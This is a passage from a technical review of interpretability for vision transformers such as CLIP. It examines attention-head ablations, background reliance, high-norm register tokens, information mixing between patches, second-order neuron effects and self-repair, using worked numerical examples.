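Three studies used the other kind of ablation, in which removing a head also affects the later layers. Madasu and colleagues set the attention weights of selected heads in the last four layers to zero, so these heads output nothing. They compared heads with the highest consistency score (5) to heads that scored 0 or 1.

In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, silencing the high-scoring heads reduced accuracy from 31.9% to 23.2% on Country-211, where the task is to recognize the country where a photograph was taken. Silencing the low-scoring heads reduced it only to 30.6%. Accuracy on pets hardly changed in either case, so heads with uniform descriptions seem to matter most for recognizing places in this model. In a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, however, silencing the high-scoring heads also lowered accuracy on pets, from 65.8% to 48.5%. The high-scoring heads include heads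 for people, animals and other subjects, so these results don't isolate the effect of location heads.

*CIGMA* (Maliha and Hougen, 2026) ranked heads by their response to the background by changing the image as well as the network. It tested InternVL2-26B and two versions of LLaVA, which give written answers to questions about images. The method first divides each image into foreground and background by searching for a small set of pixels that preserves the model's prediction when the image's average colour covers everything else. It counts the top 35% of pixels as foreground.

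CIGMA then covers the background and measures how far the predicted probabilities move. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most log 2. It repeats this with one head silenced, by setting the head's query, key, value and output weights to zero. If B is the change in the intact model and B(−h) the change without head h, the head's score is

score(h) = average over images of [B − B(−h)]

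If covering the background changes the probabilities by 0.10 in the intact model and by 0.06 without the head, the head's score is 0.04. CIGMA removes the 16 heads with the highest scores.

On Waterbirds, this raised InternVL2-26B's worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 86.2% and its average accuracy from 87.4% to 91.8%. On three collections of small images, *CIGMA* reports that accuracy rose by 7.6 to 24.8 points and background reliance fell by 79.5 to 88.1%.

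The Waterbirds result is the better evidence because the dataset determines what counts as background. CIGMA instead defines the foreground as whatever the model's prediction depends on, so if a model uses the lake to identify a waterbird, the search keeps the lake as foreground. CIGMA also scores heads only on images that the model classifies correctly. This leaves out the images that the model misclassifies because of the background, which are the most informative ones for LTC. The Waterbirds comparison would be stronger with a control that silences 16 random heads.

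Removing all 16 heads raised accuracy considerably, but when Maliha and Hougen removed only the early, middle or late ones among them, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.8 points each time. These results are hard to reconcile unless the heads interact strongly or the two sets of figures have different baselines.

On average, 12 of the 16 heads that CIGMA selected were in the first 12 blocks. Deleting the direct terms of such early heads has almost no effect in CLIP, so there would have been no reason to select them in LTC or in Gandelsman and colleagues' work. If early heads carry background information, they must act mainly through later layers. However, Maliha and Hougen tested encoders that feed a language model, which may use the encoder's output differently than CLIP does when it compares an image with a text vector.

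### When removing heads helps for other reasons

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, looked for harmful heads without examining what those heads respond to. They tested each of the 144 heads in a Chinese version of CLIP's ViT-B. Suppressing the most harmful one raised average recall in image search (the share of queries that return the right image near the top) from 79.9% to 81.1%.

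Good combinations were found with either a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates lists of heads to suppress, or gradient descent on one adjustable factor per head. Both methods need about 1,000 image-text pairs. The best lists typically contained 30 to 40% of all heads. In an English ViT-L, the genetic algorithm raised recall on COCO from 63.7% to 66.1%. When 500 ImageNet examples were added to the search data, it also raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 72.6% to 74.1%.

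The operation weakens a head without removing it completely. It multiplies the attention to all patch positions by 0.1 and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. If a position gave the class token a weight of 0.1 and the patches 0.9 in total, the new weights are about 0.53 and 0.47. The head still takes nearly half its input from the patches, and it now writes more of the class token's content into every position. The gains may therefore come partly from this redirected attention.

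Suppressing these heads helps only with a particular kind of image. On a collection of photographs and pictures of code, formulas and text, recall rose from 74.8% to 77.4% for the photographs but fell from 17.1% to 14.6% for the rest. The search for heads to suppress had used ordinary photographs, so it presumably selected heads that help with written material.

Higher accuracy after removing heads is therefore weak evidence that those heads carried background information. Removing ten random heads also improved ViT-L/14's accuracy on Waterbirds by 10 points. Comparing accuracy for the same kind of bird on different backgrounds gives better evidence, and removing the location heads changed these accuracies in the expected direction in both ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14.

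Those figures measure only direct effects. *Concept Regions Matter* (2026) found that on misclassified Waterbirds images, the direct contributions came mainly from positions on the bird, as one would expect if earlier layers had already moved background information there. Measuring this indirect effect would require removing the same location heads from the same CLIP model twice, once removing only their direct contributions and once letting the removal also affect later layers, and comparing the results on all four Waterbirds groups. Subtracting the direct gain in CLIP from CIGMA's gain in InternVL2 would not measure it, because the studies removed different heads from different models.

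## Does a position still stand for its part of the image in the late layers?

Positions on a bird can supply information about a lake only if earlier layers have moved it there. The formula for a contribution allows for this:

c(i,l,h) = P · α(i,l,h) · W(l,h) · LN(zᵢ(l−1))

P and W(l,h) are the same for every image, so everything specific to the picture comes from the attention weight α and the vector zᵢ(l−1). In layer 21 of ViT-L/14, the first of the four layers whose direct contributions matter for classification, that vector is

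zᵢ(20) = zᵢ(0) + Σₗ aᵢ(l) + Σₗ mᵢ(l)

where l runs from 1 to 20, and aᵢ(l) and mᵢ(l) are what the attention and MLP blocks of layer l add at position i. Only zᵢ(0), the embedded patch, depends on patch i alone. Each of the 20 attention outputs draws on all 257 positions, and the MLP blocks then transform the mixture.

According to *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025), attention splits into local contributions only if each vector is computed from a single patch alone. A standard vision transformer stops meeting this condition after its first attention block. From then on, the decomposition shows which position the class token took information from, but not where in the image that information originated.

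### A two-patch example

This example uses an image with one object patch and one background patch, and a single text direction. Each number below measures how strongly a vector points along that direction. The example leaves out MLP blocks and normalization.

The object patch starts at 0.2 and the background patch at 0.8. Layer 1 adds half of the background's value to the object position, which now holds 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The class token then attends to the object position with weight 0.9 and to the background position with weight 0.1. The output is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62.

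The direct method credits the object position with 0.54 of this. But two thirds of what that position held came from the background, so tracing the values back to the input gives a different division:

| | Object | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | 0.54 (87%) | 0.08 (13%) | 0.62 |
| Traced to the input | 0.18 (29%) | 0.44 (71%) | 0.62 |

Both rows add up to the exact output, so checking the sum can't reveal the difference. Its size depends on how much of the background's value layer 1 copies to the object position:

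| Share copied | Output | Background, direct | Background, traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 24% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 13% | 71% |

Without copying, the direct and traced shares agree. Copying only a tenth makes the background's traced share almost twice its direct share. The background position's direct share also falls as the output depends more on the background, when it should rise.

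### Attention weights depend on other regions

Tracing treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't predict what would happen without the background either. Suppose deleting the background moves all attention to the object. The object position then holds only its original 0.2, so the output is 1 × 0.2 = 0.20. The output drops by 0.42 rather than the traced 0.44, because the object's own 0.2 has a weight of 1 instead of 0.9.

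Deleting the object and moving all attention to the background raises the output from 0.62 to 0.80, even though both methods gave the object a positive share.

A lake in the picture can change the attention weight of a position on the bird in several ways. The keys of the lake's positions compete with the bird's in the softmax. The class token may already have collected information about the lake, which changes its query. Earlier attention may also have written lake information into the bird's position, which changes that position's key.

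A region can therefore strongly affect the output without contributing any content. Suppose the bird's position holds 1 along the text direction and all other positions hold 0. The class token gives the bird a weight of 0.6 when the lake is in the picture and 0.3 when it isn't. Deleting the lake halves the output, but both the direct method and tracing assign the lake a contribution of zero.

### High-norm tokens

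At some positions, the vector retains almost nothing of the original patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that the attention maps of many vision transformers have bright spots in empty parts of the image, such as a plain wall or sky. The vectors at these positions are about ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of the patch vectors were longer than 150, while most were shorter than 100.

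These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, where the network could lose the local content at little cost. Darcet and colleagues tested what the vectors contained by training linear models on single tokens from DINOv2:

| What the linear model predicts | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
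|---|---|---|
| Position in the image, accuracy (%) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Pixels of the patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet category, accuracy (%) | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Aircraft model, accuracy (%) | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Car model, accuracy (%) | 10.8 | 85.2 |

High-norm tokens contain less information about their own patch than other tokens do, and far more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative positions to store information about the whole image. They therefore added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input. Registers correspond to no patch, and the encoder discards them at the end. Models trained with registers no longer formed high-norm tokens at patch positions. Registers barely changed the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP model from OpenCLIP, which was 60.1% with them and 59.9% without.

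Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found how the high-norm tokens form. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, they appear after the MLP block of the seventh of twelve layers (layer 6 in the paper, which counts from zero). In that block, fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at these positions. Each neuron writes a fixed vector scaled by its activation, and the vectors of these register neurons have very large values in a few entries.

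Jiang and colleagues showed that register neurons cause the high-norm tokens by changing where the neurons activate. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation to a position of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high-norm token then appeared at the chosen position and attracted the class token's attention. Doing the same with randomly selected neurons had no such effect.

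Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere lowered the ViT-B/16's zero-shot accuracy by about 20%. Moving their activations to an extra token outside the image left accuracy unchanged, at 71.3% in the ViT-B/16 and 76.4% in the ViT-L/14. CLIP evidently needs a high-norm token, but that token doesn't have to be at a patch position.

Later layers may need the token mainly as a constant that attracts attention, so the 20% loss doesn't prove that CLIP uses it to store information about the image. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to add can put its weight on a token that contributes almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues report evidence for such a role in DINOv2, where splitting the activations among five extra tokens instead of one hardly changed what the tokens contributed to the other positions (cosine similarity 0.985). They also cite Darcet and colleagues'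 suggestion that OpenCLIP's value matrices mostly cancel the high-norm vectors.

High-norm tokens erase local content in CLIP. Jiang and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP on about 1,000 photographs with a misleading word written over the object, and it classified 50.5% of them as the written word. Moving high-norm tokens onto the word reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the word (7.6%). Layer normalization could explain the erasure, because a few enormous entries in a token make it shrink all the others before they reach the next block.

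### Does a median filter remove their influence?

CHILI applies a median filter to the finished contribution maps to remove high-norm tokens. The filter runs after the encoder, so it can change the maps but not the computation that produced them.

The filter may remove a high-norm token's own value from the map, but part of the token's influence remains because it takes attention away from other positions. Suppose a head gives a high-norm token a weight of 0.6 and the object position a weight of 0.3, and the object's value along the text direction is 0.10. The object then contributes 0.03. Without the high-norm token, the softmax would rescale the other weights, raising the object's weight to 0.75 and its contribution to 0.075. The filter doesn't rescale the weights, so the object's contribution stays at 0.03.

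The filter also doesn't remove any information that other positions took from the high-norm tokens in the intervening layers. *FlowCut* (2025) reports that in the deep layers of vision-language models' vision encoders, every patch token directs much of its attention to the same few "hub tokens". The class token's attention gradually converges on them too. If these hubs are the high-norm tokens, their information can reach every position. A median filter removes isolated values but keeps smooth ones, so it would leave information spread evenly over neighbouring positions.

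The filter may not find the high-norm tokens. It looks for unusual values in a contribution map, but what makes these tokens unusual is their vector length, which layer normalization removes before a head computes its values. A high-norm token can still contribute a lot if it receives a large attention weight. But if the value matrices cancel most of its vector, as Darcet and colleagues suggest, its contribution is much lower than its neighbours', and the filter replaces it with a value from them. Kazmierczak and colleagues call the role of these tokens ambiguous because they could not determine what the tokens store.

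Moving the high-norm tokens to an extra token before computing the contributions would be a better way to clean the map. This already works for ordinary attention maps. When Jiang and colleagues segmented ImageNet photographs using the class token's average attention in OpenCLIP's last layer, the move raised mIoU from 34.7 to 40.0 and mAP from 79.2 to 82.1, though pixel accuracy fell from 76.0 to 74.2%. The gain for contribution maps could be smaller if the value matrices already suppress the high-norm tokens. Patch positions can also attend to the extra token, so its content can still enter their vectors.

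### How much do ordinary positions mix?

Ordinary positions also contain information from elsewhere in the image, so a map that leaves out the 2% of positions that have lost their local meaning is not necessarily reliable. In Darcet and colleagues' test, one randomly chosen ordinary token was enough to identify the ImageNet category in 65.8% of images. The token's own square of the image, 14 pixels wide and often background, could hardly show enough to distinguish 1,000 categories.

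The same token also keeps a good deal of local information. The linear model that predicted a token's position was off by an average of 0.79 for ordinary tokens and 5.09 for high-norm tokens, presumably in patches. But position is an easy test, because the encoder adds it to every patch at the start.

A position can hold both local and global information because the residual stream adds new content without deleting the old. *Beyond Compression* (2026) summarizes earlier comparisons with convolutional networks and reports that vision transformers take in global information in their early layers, while residual connections help preserve local detail. *FlowCut* describes the exchange between patches as local in shallow layers and long-range only in deeper ones. The two accounts are compatible if most early attention is local but a few heads already attend across the image, as Dosovitskiy and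 colleagues observed.

Jiang and colleagues' experiment with written words also suggests that information mixes slowly between positions at first. Their intervention changes vectors inside the network, after the first attention blocks may already have spread the word's content to other positions. It worked as well as painting over the word's pixels, so little usable information about the word had probably spread by then.

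The most direct measurements concern parts of the same object. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, asked whether the vectors on a bird's head say more about the head than the vectors on its wing do. They divided each object into parts and trained a linear classifier on each part's vectors to predict attributes such as the colour of the bill. Their measure, part specificity, is

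PS = mAP from the matching part − mAP from the other parts

where mAP is the accuracy of the ranking of images by attribute. If PS is near zero, the wrong part predicts an attribute almost as well as the right one.

A low value could also mean that the attributes occur together, as when birds with a black head usually have black wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore computed PS in two ways. With late masking, the network processes the whole image before they average the patch tokens of one part. With early masking, the part's patches can exchange information only with each other. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) explains that this requires blocking attention across the mask in every layer.

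| Model | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| MAE, ViT-B/16 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

On faces, CLIP's part specificity is about seven times as high when the parts can't exchange information. On birds it is only 2.5 times as high, probably because the attributes of birds are more strongly correlated. Aniraj and colleagues also tested models, including SelfPatch and SAM, trained in ways meant to keep representations local. With late masking, SelfPatch scored higher than CLIP on both birds (0.047) and faces (0.056). SAM, which learned from segmentation masks, scored higher than CLIP on faces (0.094) but lower on birds (0.017). Both models' scores on faces are far below the early-masking values in the table, but SelfPatch's score on birds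 is within the range of those values.

The comparison probably overstates the mixing somewhat. Late masking averages patch tokens, whereas early masking evidently uses a class token that attends only to the part. CLIP's training shapes the class token directly but not the final patch tokens, so leakage is not the only difference between the two methods. A linear classifier can also use information that no late attention head passes to the class token. Still, the low late-masking values show that vectors on one part of a face predict attributes of the other parts almost as well as they predict attributes of their own part.

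This kind of mixing hardly matters for separating a dog from a lawn, since all the positions involved belong to the dog, but it matters a great deal when the text is "tail". If positions on the head and positions on the tail each contain information about both parts, a contribution from either place is poor evidence of which part CLIP responded to. This may be one reason CHILI's object score detects parts only slightly better than chance, although position maps outline whole animals fairly well.

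### Does information move from the object to the background?

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that it does. They measured the cosine similarity between each final patch token and the class token, then checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the object's box. In OpenCLIP's vision transformer, it was inside the box in only 39.8% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 53.9% in a CLIP ResNet. Adding registers didn't help, as the rate was then 37.6%. High-norm tokens therefore can't be the main reason why background positions resemble the class token.

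Shi and colleagues then took a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels and covered the patches of the input image whose final vectors were most similar to the class token. Accuracy did not fall even with more than half of the patches covered, and it rose by up to 1.2%. Covering the least similar patches instead lowered accuracy by up to 60%. They conclude that information about the object had spread into the background during processing.

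The conclusion is plausible, but similarity alone doesn't establish it. Background tokens and the class token could also resemble each other because both contain a component that is the same in every image. The test also concerns final patch tokens, which are a poor guide to where CLIP's class token gets its information. On everyday photographs, Liu and colleagues found the strongest last-layer contribution inside the object's box about two thirds of the time.

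If the spread is real, the direct method would credit the background for information that came from the object, which is the reverse of the error in the two-patch example. A reader of the map would then overestimate how much CLIP depends on context. Mixing therefore makes the division between object and background less certain, but we can't infer from it which of the two the map favours.

### What happens when patches can exchange less?

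Training a network with restricted attention shows how much of its accuracy depends on information passing between patches. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) does this with a ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers of three heads each, on 100 ImageNet categories. The network classifies the image from the average of its final patch vectors rather than from a class token, so each patch contributes directly to the prediction.

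Murphy put an information bottleneck behind each of the 36 heads. The bottleneck turns the head's output into a noisy code, and a decoder reconstructs the output from the code before it enters the residual stream. Training then minimizes

loss = classification loss + β · Σ KL

where the KL divergence measures how far the code's distribution departs from fixed random noise. It sets an upper limit on how much information the code transmits, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A large β makes communication expensive.

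Without any attention, the network still reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for an unrestricted one. Allowing about one nat of communication per ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and allowing about one nat per patch raised it by roughly 2 more. On most images, the networks gave similar probabilities no matter how much their patches could communicate.

The individual votes changed more than the final results. Murphy measured the diversity of the votes as 1/Σp², where p is the share of patches voting for a category, so an even split between two categories gives 2. Without attention, the value often exceeded 50 in a single image. Attention between patches brought their votes closer to agreement, which raises accuracy but makes each patch's vote less informative about its own square of the image.

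With β = 10, only one head remained active, and 99% of patches received less than 0.5 nats from it. The head seemed to mark patches that belonged to a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy pasted copies of a patch into 4, 16 or 64 other places in the same image, and the head's message shifted further with each increase. With β = 0.01, all 36 heads were active and most patches received information. A network thus exchanges much more information when communication is penalized less, even though local evidence alone gives most of its accuracy.

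Two other experiments restricted the exchange of information between patches on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet categories. Shi and colleagues limited attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small. Jeanneret and colleagues built the Hindered Transformer (HiT), in which patches never exchange information.

| Network | Restriction | Accuracy, restricted (%) | Accuracy, unrestricted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
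| Murphy, ViT-Tiny, 100 categories | No attention | 69.2 | 78.2 |
| Shi and colleagues, ViT-Small | Attention within windows | 63.9 | 72.3 |
| Jeanneret and colleagues, HiT-B | No exchange between patches | 71.5 | 83.6 |

The windows also made the final patch tokens more local. The most similar patch lay inside the object's box in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%. Limiting attention in only four layers affected both accuracy (71.7%) and localization (52.1%) much less.

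None of these networks is a CLIP model. CLIP is trained to pick the right caption out of 32,768, and captions often describe relations between things in different places, so the exchange of information between positions may well matter more in CLIP than in a network that only classifies images.

HiT shows what a network needs for its position contributions to be truly local:

z₀(l) = z₀(l−1) + Attention(from z₀(l−1) to the patches)

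zᵢ(l) = zᵢ(l−1) + MLP(zᵢ(l−1))

Patch vectors change only through MLP blocks, which work on each position separately, and the class token changes only through attention. The class token's final state is therefore a sum of terms that each contain information from a single patch. The lack of exchange between patches explains only part of the 12.1-point accuracy gap, since the class token also loses its MLP blocks and Jeanneret and colleagues believe that training had not converged. Averaging blocks of four neighbouring patches at some stages raised accuracy to 75.0% but made the map coarser.

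Even in HiT, only the content of each term is local. The attention weights come from a softmax over all patches, and the class token's query depends on what earlier layers added to it, so deleting the lake can still change how much the bird contributes.

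## How much passes through the paths that the direct decomposition leaves out?

CLIP's MLP blocks seem almost irrelevant in the direct decomposition because it attributes what they write at the patch positions to the attention heads. Gandelsman and colleagues' 2024 study of CLIP's neurons traced the MLP blocks' output one step further, through the later attention heads, and found that it has a large effect.

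### From a neuron to the image vector

An MLP block has a row of neurons between its two layers of weights, 3,072 in ViT-B/32. Neuron n of layer l takes the normalized vector at position i as input and produces a single number, its activation p(i,l,n). The block multiplies this number by the neuron's fixed vector w(l,n) and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

That addition stays in the stream, so every later head that reads position i also reads the neuron's output. Head h of a later layer l′ multiplies what it reads by its attention weight α(i,l′,h) and its matrix W(l′,h), and the matrix P then projects the result into the joint space. All these steps are linear once the attention weights and the normalization scales are fixed, which makes it possible to separate out the neuron's share. Summed over positions and later heads, this share is the neuron's second-order effect:

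φ(l,n) = Σ p(i,l,n) · α(i,l′,h) · P · W(l′,h) · w(l,n)

The sum runs over all positions i, all heads h and all layers l′ after layer l. Only the activation and the attention weight differ from image to image. The product P · W(l′,h) · w(l,n) depends on the network's weights alone. (In their experiments, Gandelsman and colleagues also include the normalization scales and divide the constant parts equally among the neurons.)

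Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at a position on a duck and 0.5 at a position on the lake. Two later heads read these positions. The last column gives the inner product of the fixed path with the text vector for "duck".

| | Attention to duck | Attention to lake | Fixed path, "duck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Head 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.01 |

Through head 1, the neuron adds (2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) × 0.05 = 0.0625. Through head 2, it adds (2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) × (−0.01) = −0.0065. The neuron's second-order effect on the match with "duck" is therefore 0.056, although its direct effect from these two positions is exactly zero.

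The direct contributions already include second-order effects, because c(i,l′,h) includes everything that head h reads from position i. Adding the two would therefore count the second-order effects twice. The formula splits each head's contribution by the earlier neuron that supplied the content, but it does not show where that neuron's input came from, which may have been other positions.

### Which neurons matter, and for which images?

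Gandelsman and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers. One layer at a time, they replaced the second-order effects of all its neurons with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images, then measured zero-shot accuracy on the validation images. Accuracy fell most for the ninth to eleventh layers (numbered 8 to 10 in the paper, starting from zero), which come just before the attention blocks with the largest direct effects. Neurons in the last layer have no second-order effect because no attention block follows them. In a ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller and the effect was spread over more layers.

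Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that each neuron's second-order effect is significant for less than 2% of images, and these images differ from neuron to neuron. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept each neuron's effect only on the images where it was largest and used the average everywhere else. It fell significantly when they instead replaced only the 100 largest effects of each neuron with the average. In a few example photographs, between 29 and 59 neurons of layer 9 were strongly active, meaning that each one's effect exceeded 98% of the values found across ImageNet.

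Their third finding is that each neuron's effect lies roughly along a single direction r in the joint space, so that

φ(image) ≈ x(image) · r + b

where x is a number that changes with the image and b is the neuron's average effect. To find r, they used principal component analysis, which picks the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Replacing every neuron's effect with this approximation caused a negligible drop in accuracy.

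A single direction might approximate a neuron's indirect effect because, for any one head, the direction P · W(l′,h) · w(l,n) is fixed, and the image determines only how much the neuron contributes along it. The approximation could fail because different heads map the same neuron to different directions, so the direction of the sum shifts whenever the balance of attention between heads changes. In layer 9, the first direction explained 48.2% of the variance, and most of the remaining variance evidently doesn't help to tell ImageNet's categories apart.

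The loss from merging heads is easier to see in CLIP's ResNet encoder, where one direction per neuron is not enough. Bu and Gandelsman got 69.0% accuracy with two directions per neuron, 69.7% with three and 70.0% with four, compared with 70.7% for the full model. One direction is enough for a neuron-head pair, which follows almost directly from the algebra because each pair writes in only one direction.

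Gandelsman and colleagues wrote each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of text vectors, and with 128 texts per neuron they came close to the original accuracy. Many neurons respond to unrelated subjects. For example, the descriptions of one neuron in layer 9 include a stretch limousine and a pinstripe suit, and its closest single words include "yacht" and "cabriolet". Neurons are smaller units than heads, but one that responds to both cars and boats is no easier to label as "object" or "context" than a head is.

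### Two ways to remove a layer of neurons

For layer 9, Gandelsman and colleagues compared the second-order ablation with an ordinary one, in which they replaced every neuron's activation with its average for that position and let all later layers recompute. The paper calls the result the "indirect effect", but this report calls it the total effect.

| Averaged out in layer 9 | Later layers | Accuracy (%) | Variance explained by one direction (%) |
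|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order effects | Held as they were | 29.6 | 48.2 |
| The neurons' whole output | Recomputed | 52.3 | 11.0 |

The paper shows the intact model's accuracy only as a line in a graph. Radford and colleagues reported 63.2% for this model in 2021, so the two ablations lowered accuracy by roughly 34 and 11 percentage points.

The second ablation does less damage than the first, even though it removes both the second-order effects and the neurons' contribution to later queries, keys and MLP blocks. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to self-repair, in which later components make up for what is missing. They also point out that many neurons encode the same concept, which hides the role of any one of them. This redundancy can explain why removing a single neuron does little, but it can explain the 52.3% only if the duplicates are in other layers, because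 this ablation removed all the neurons of layer 9 together.

The gap of 22.7 points shows that recomputing the later layers offsets much of the damage, but not how. Later heads may have added evidence that they don't normally supply, or attention may have moved to positions that were still informative. Later layers may instead always cancel part of what layer 9 writes. The second-order ablation would then remove the neurons' output but leave the cancelling terms in place, which would push the image vector too far in the other direction. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the later heads' direct terms before and after the ablation, as researchers have done in language models.

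### Self-repair in language models

McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output for a different prompt, and measured the logit of the most likely next word, which is the model's score for that word before the softmax. They also checked how the direct effect of every later layer changed. In one example, replacing the output of layer 18's attention block made layer 20's attention block contribute more.

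After the ablation, the late MLP blocks also changed, lowering the score of the most likely word less than they do in the intact model. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that others had suggested as their cause.

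Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test with single heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many late heads in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

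The final layer normalization alone possibly accounted for 30% of it, because it usually enlarges the remaining terms when a head is removed. This can't explain much of the gap in CLIP, since rescaling the image vector hardly affects which category scores highest. The normalizations inside the later blocks could still contribute.

A more recent study disputes that anything gets repaired. In Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, the task was to judge statements true or false, and one or two neurons carried about half of the model's verdict. Instead of just deleting their signal, the study varied its strength λ from 1 (intact) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal of the opposite statement). The contribution E of a later unit then followed a straight line:

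E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues examined in four models, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths to within 9% of a unit's range in the median case. A backup that switches on when something breaks would produce a bend or a step instead. Ahmad and colleagues therefore describe the units with negative slopes as counterweights, which already oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less when it weakens. They selected units connected with words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other tasks.

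A backup makes only the ablation misleading, because a map of direct contributions still describes the intact run correctly. With a counterweight, a head's direct contribution overstates its net effect even in the intact run. Suppose one head adds 3 by reading from the object, and a later head always offsets 2 of that by reading from the background. The map then shows 3 for the object and −2 for the background, although the first head's net effect is 1.

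It isn't clear that CLIP contains such counterweights. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other in five of seven families of language models. The vectors that two such layers add have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and the opposition grows when the first layer's output is scaled up. They also cite work that found positive similarities in vision transformers.

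### What happens in vision models?

The closest controlled evidence in vision comes from image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, mean-ablated the blocks of MambaVision, which combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks that pass information along the sequence of patches step by step. In the smallest version, ablating a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average. Ablating all six attention blocks together lowered it by 20.6 points, almost seven times the sum of the losses from ablating each one alone.

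Larger disturbances might compound in this way regardless of their content. To test this, Kousar and Zia disturbed the same six blocks by the same amounts but shuffled the entries of each disturbance, using one shuffle for all blocks of a stage so that the disturbances stayed aligned. Accuracy fell by 7.8 points, about two and a half times the sum of the separate losses. Most of the damage from the real ablation therefore came from losing what the blocks had computed, and blocks of the same type evidently compensate for each other's loss.

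That result is consistent with self-repair, but equally consistent with redundancy. Suppose "dog" scores higher than "wolf" because two heads each add 0.02 to the difference, while everything else subtracts 0.01. Removing one head leaves a difference of 0.01, so the answer is still "dog", even though no later component has changed its output to compensate. Removing both makes the difference −0.01, and the answer changes. A researcher who removed the heads one at a time and looked only at accuracy would conclude that neither contributed, although each has a large direct effect.

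*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports this pattern in models that answer questions about images. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed the answer to many questions. In 85.5% of these cases, removing any one of the heads alone did not change the answer, though each single removal still shifted the model's preference between answers. In PaliGemma 3B, the corresponding figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. The reliability of ablating one head at a time therefore depends on the model.

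In CLIP itself, the effects of heads can also combine without one head compensating for another. When Lin and colleagues suppressed all the heads that had individually harmed image search, the results improved more than when they suppressed any one of those heads alone.

In Kousar and Zia's control on the first layer of DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, the real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points, while shuffled disturbances of the same size caused a drop of 10.1. The damage from an ablation can thus depend heavily on the direction of the change, not only on how much useful information it removes. Subtracting shuffled vectors of the same size from CLIP's image vector would show how much of the drop to 29.6% is specific to the neurons of layer 9. Without that control, the 29.6% shows that CLIP's output depends on these second-order terms, but does not measure how much information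 they carry.

### Segmenting images with neurons

Gandelsman and colleagues also used neurons to outline objects. For a class name with text vector t, they chose the 200 neurons from layers 8 to 10 with the largest absolute value of ⟨r, t⟩. They averaged these neurons' activations at each patch, rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1, and counted everything above 0.5 as object. The table compares this neuron map with the position map and a map of the attention weights alone, all on ImageNet-segmentation.

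| Map | Pixel accuracy (%) | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.0 |
| Position map | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| Neuron map | 78.1 | 59.0 | 84.9 |

The neuron map scores higher on all three measures, though only by 0.9 points of mIoU. The mAP doesn't depend on a threshold and rises by a similar amount, so the gain is probably real but small. According to the paper, the position map tends to highlight single distinctive parts of an object, while the neuron map covers more of it.

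This doesn't mean that second-order effects locate the evidence for a score better than direct contributions do, because the neuron map does not show second-order effects. A map that did would give each position the value

s(i) = Σ p(i,l,n) · α(i,l′,h) · ⟨P · W(l′,h) · w(l,n), t⟩

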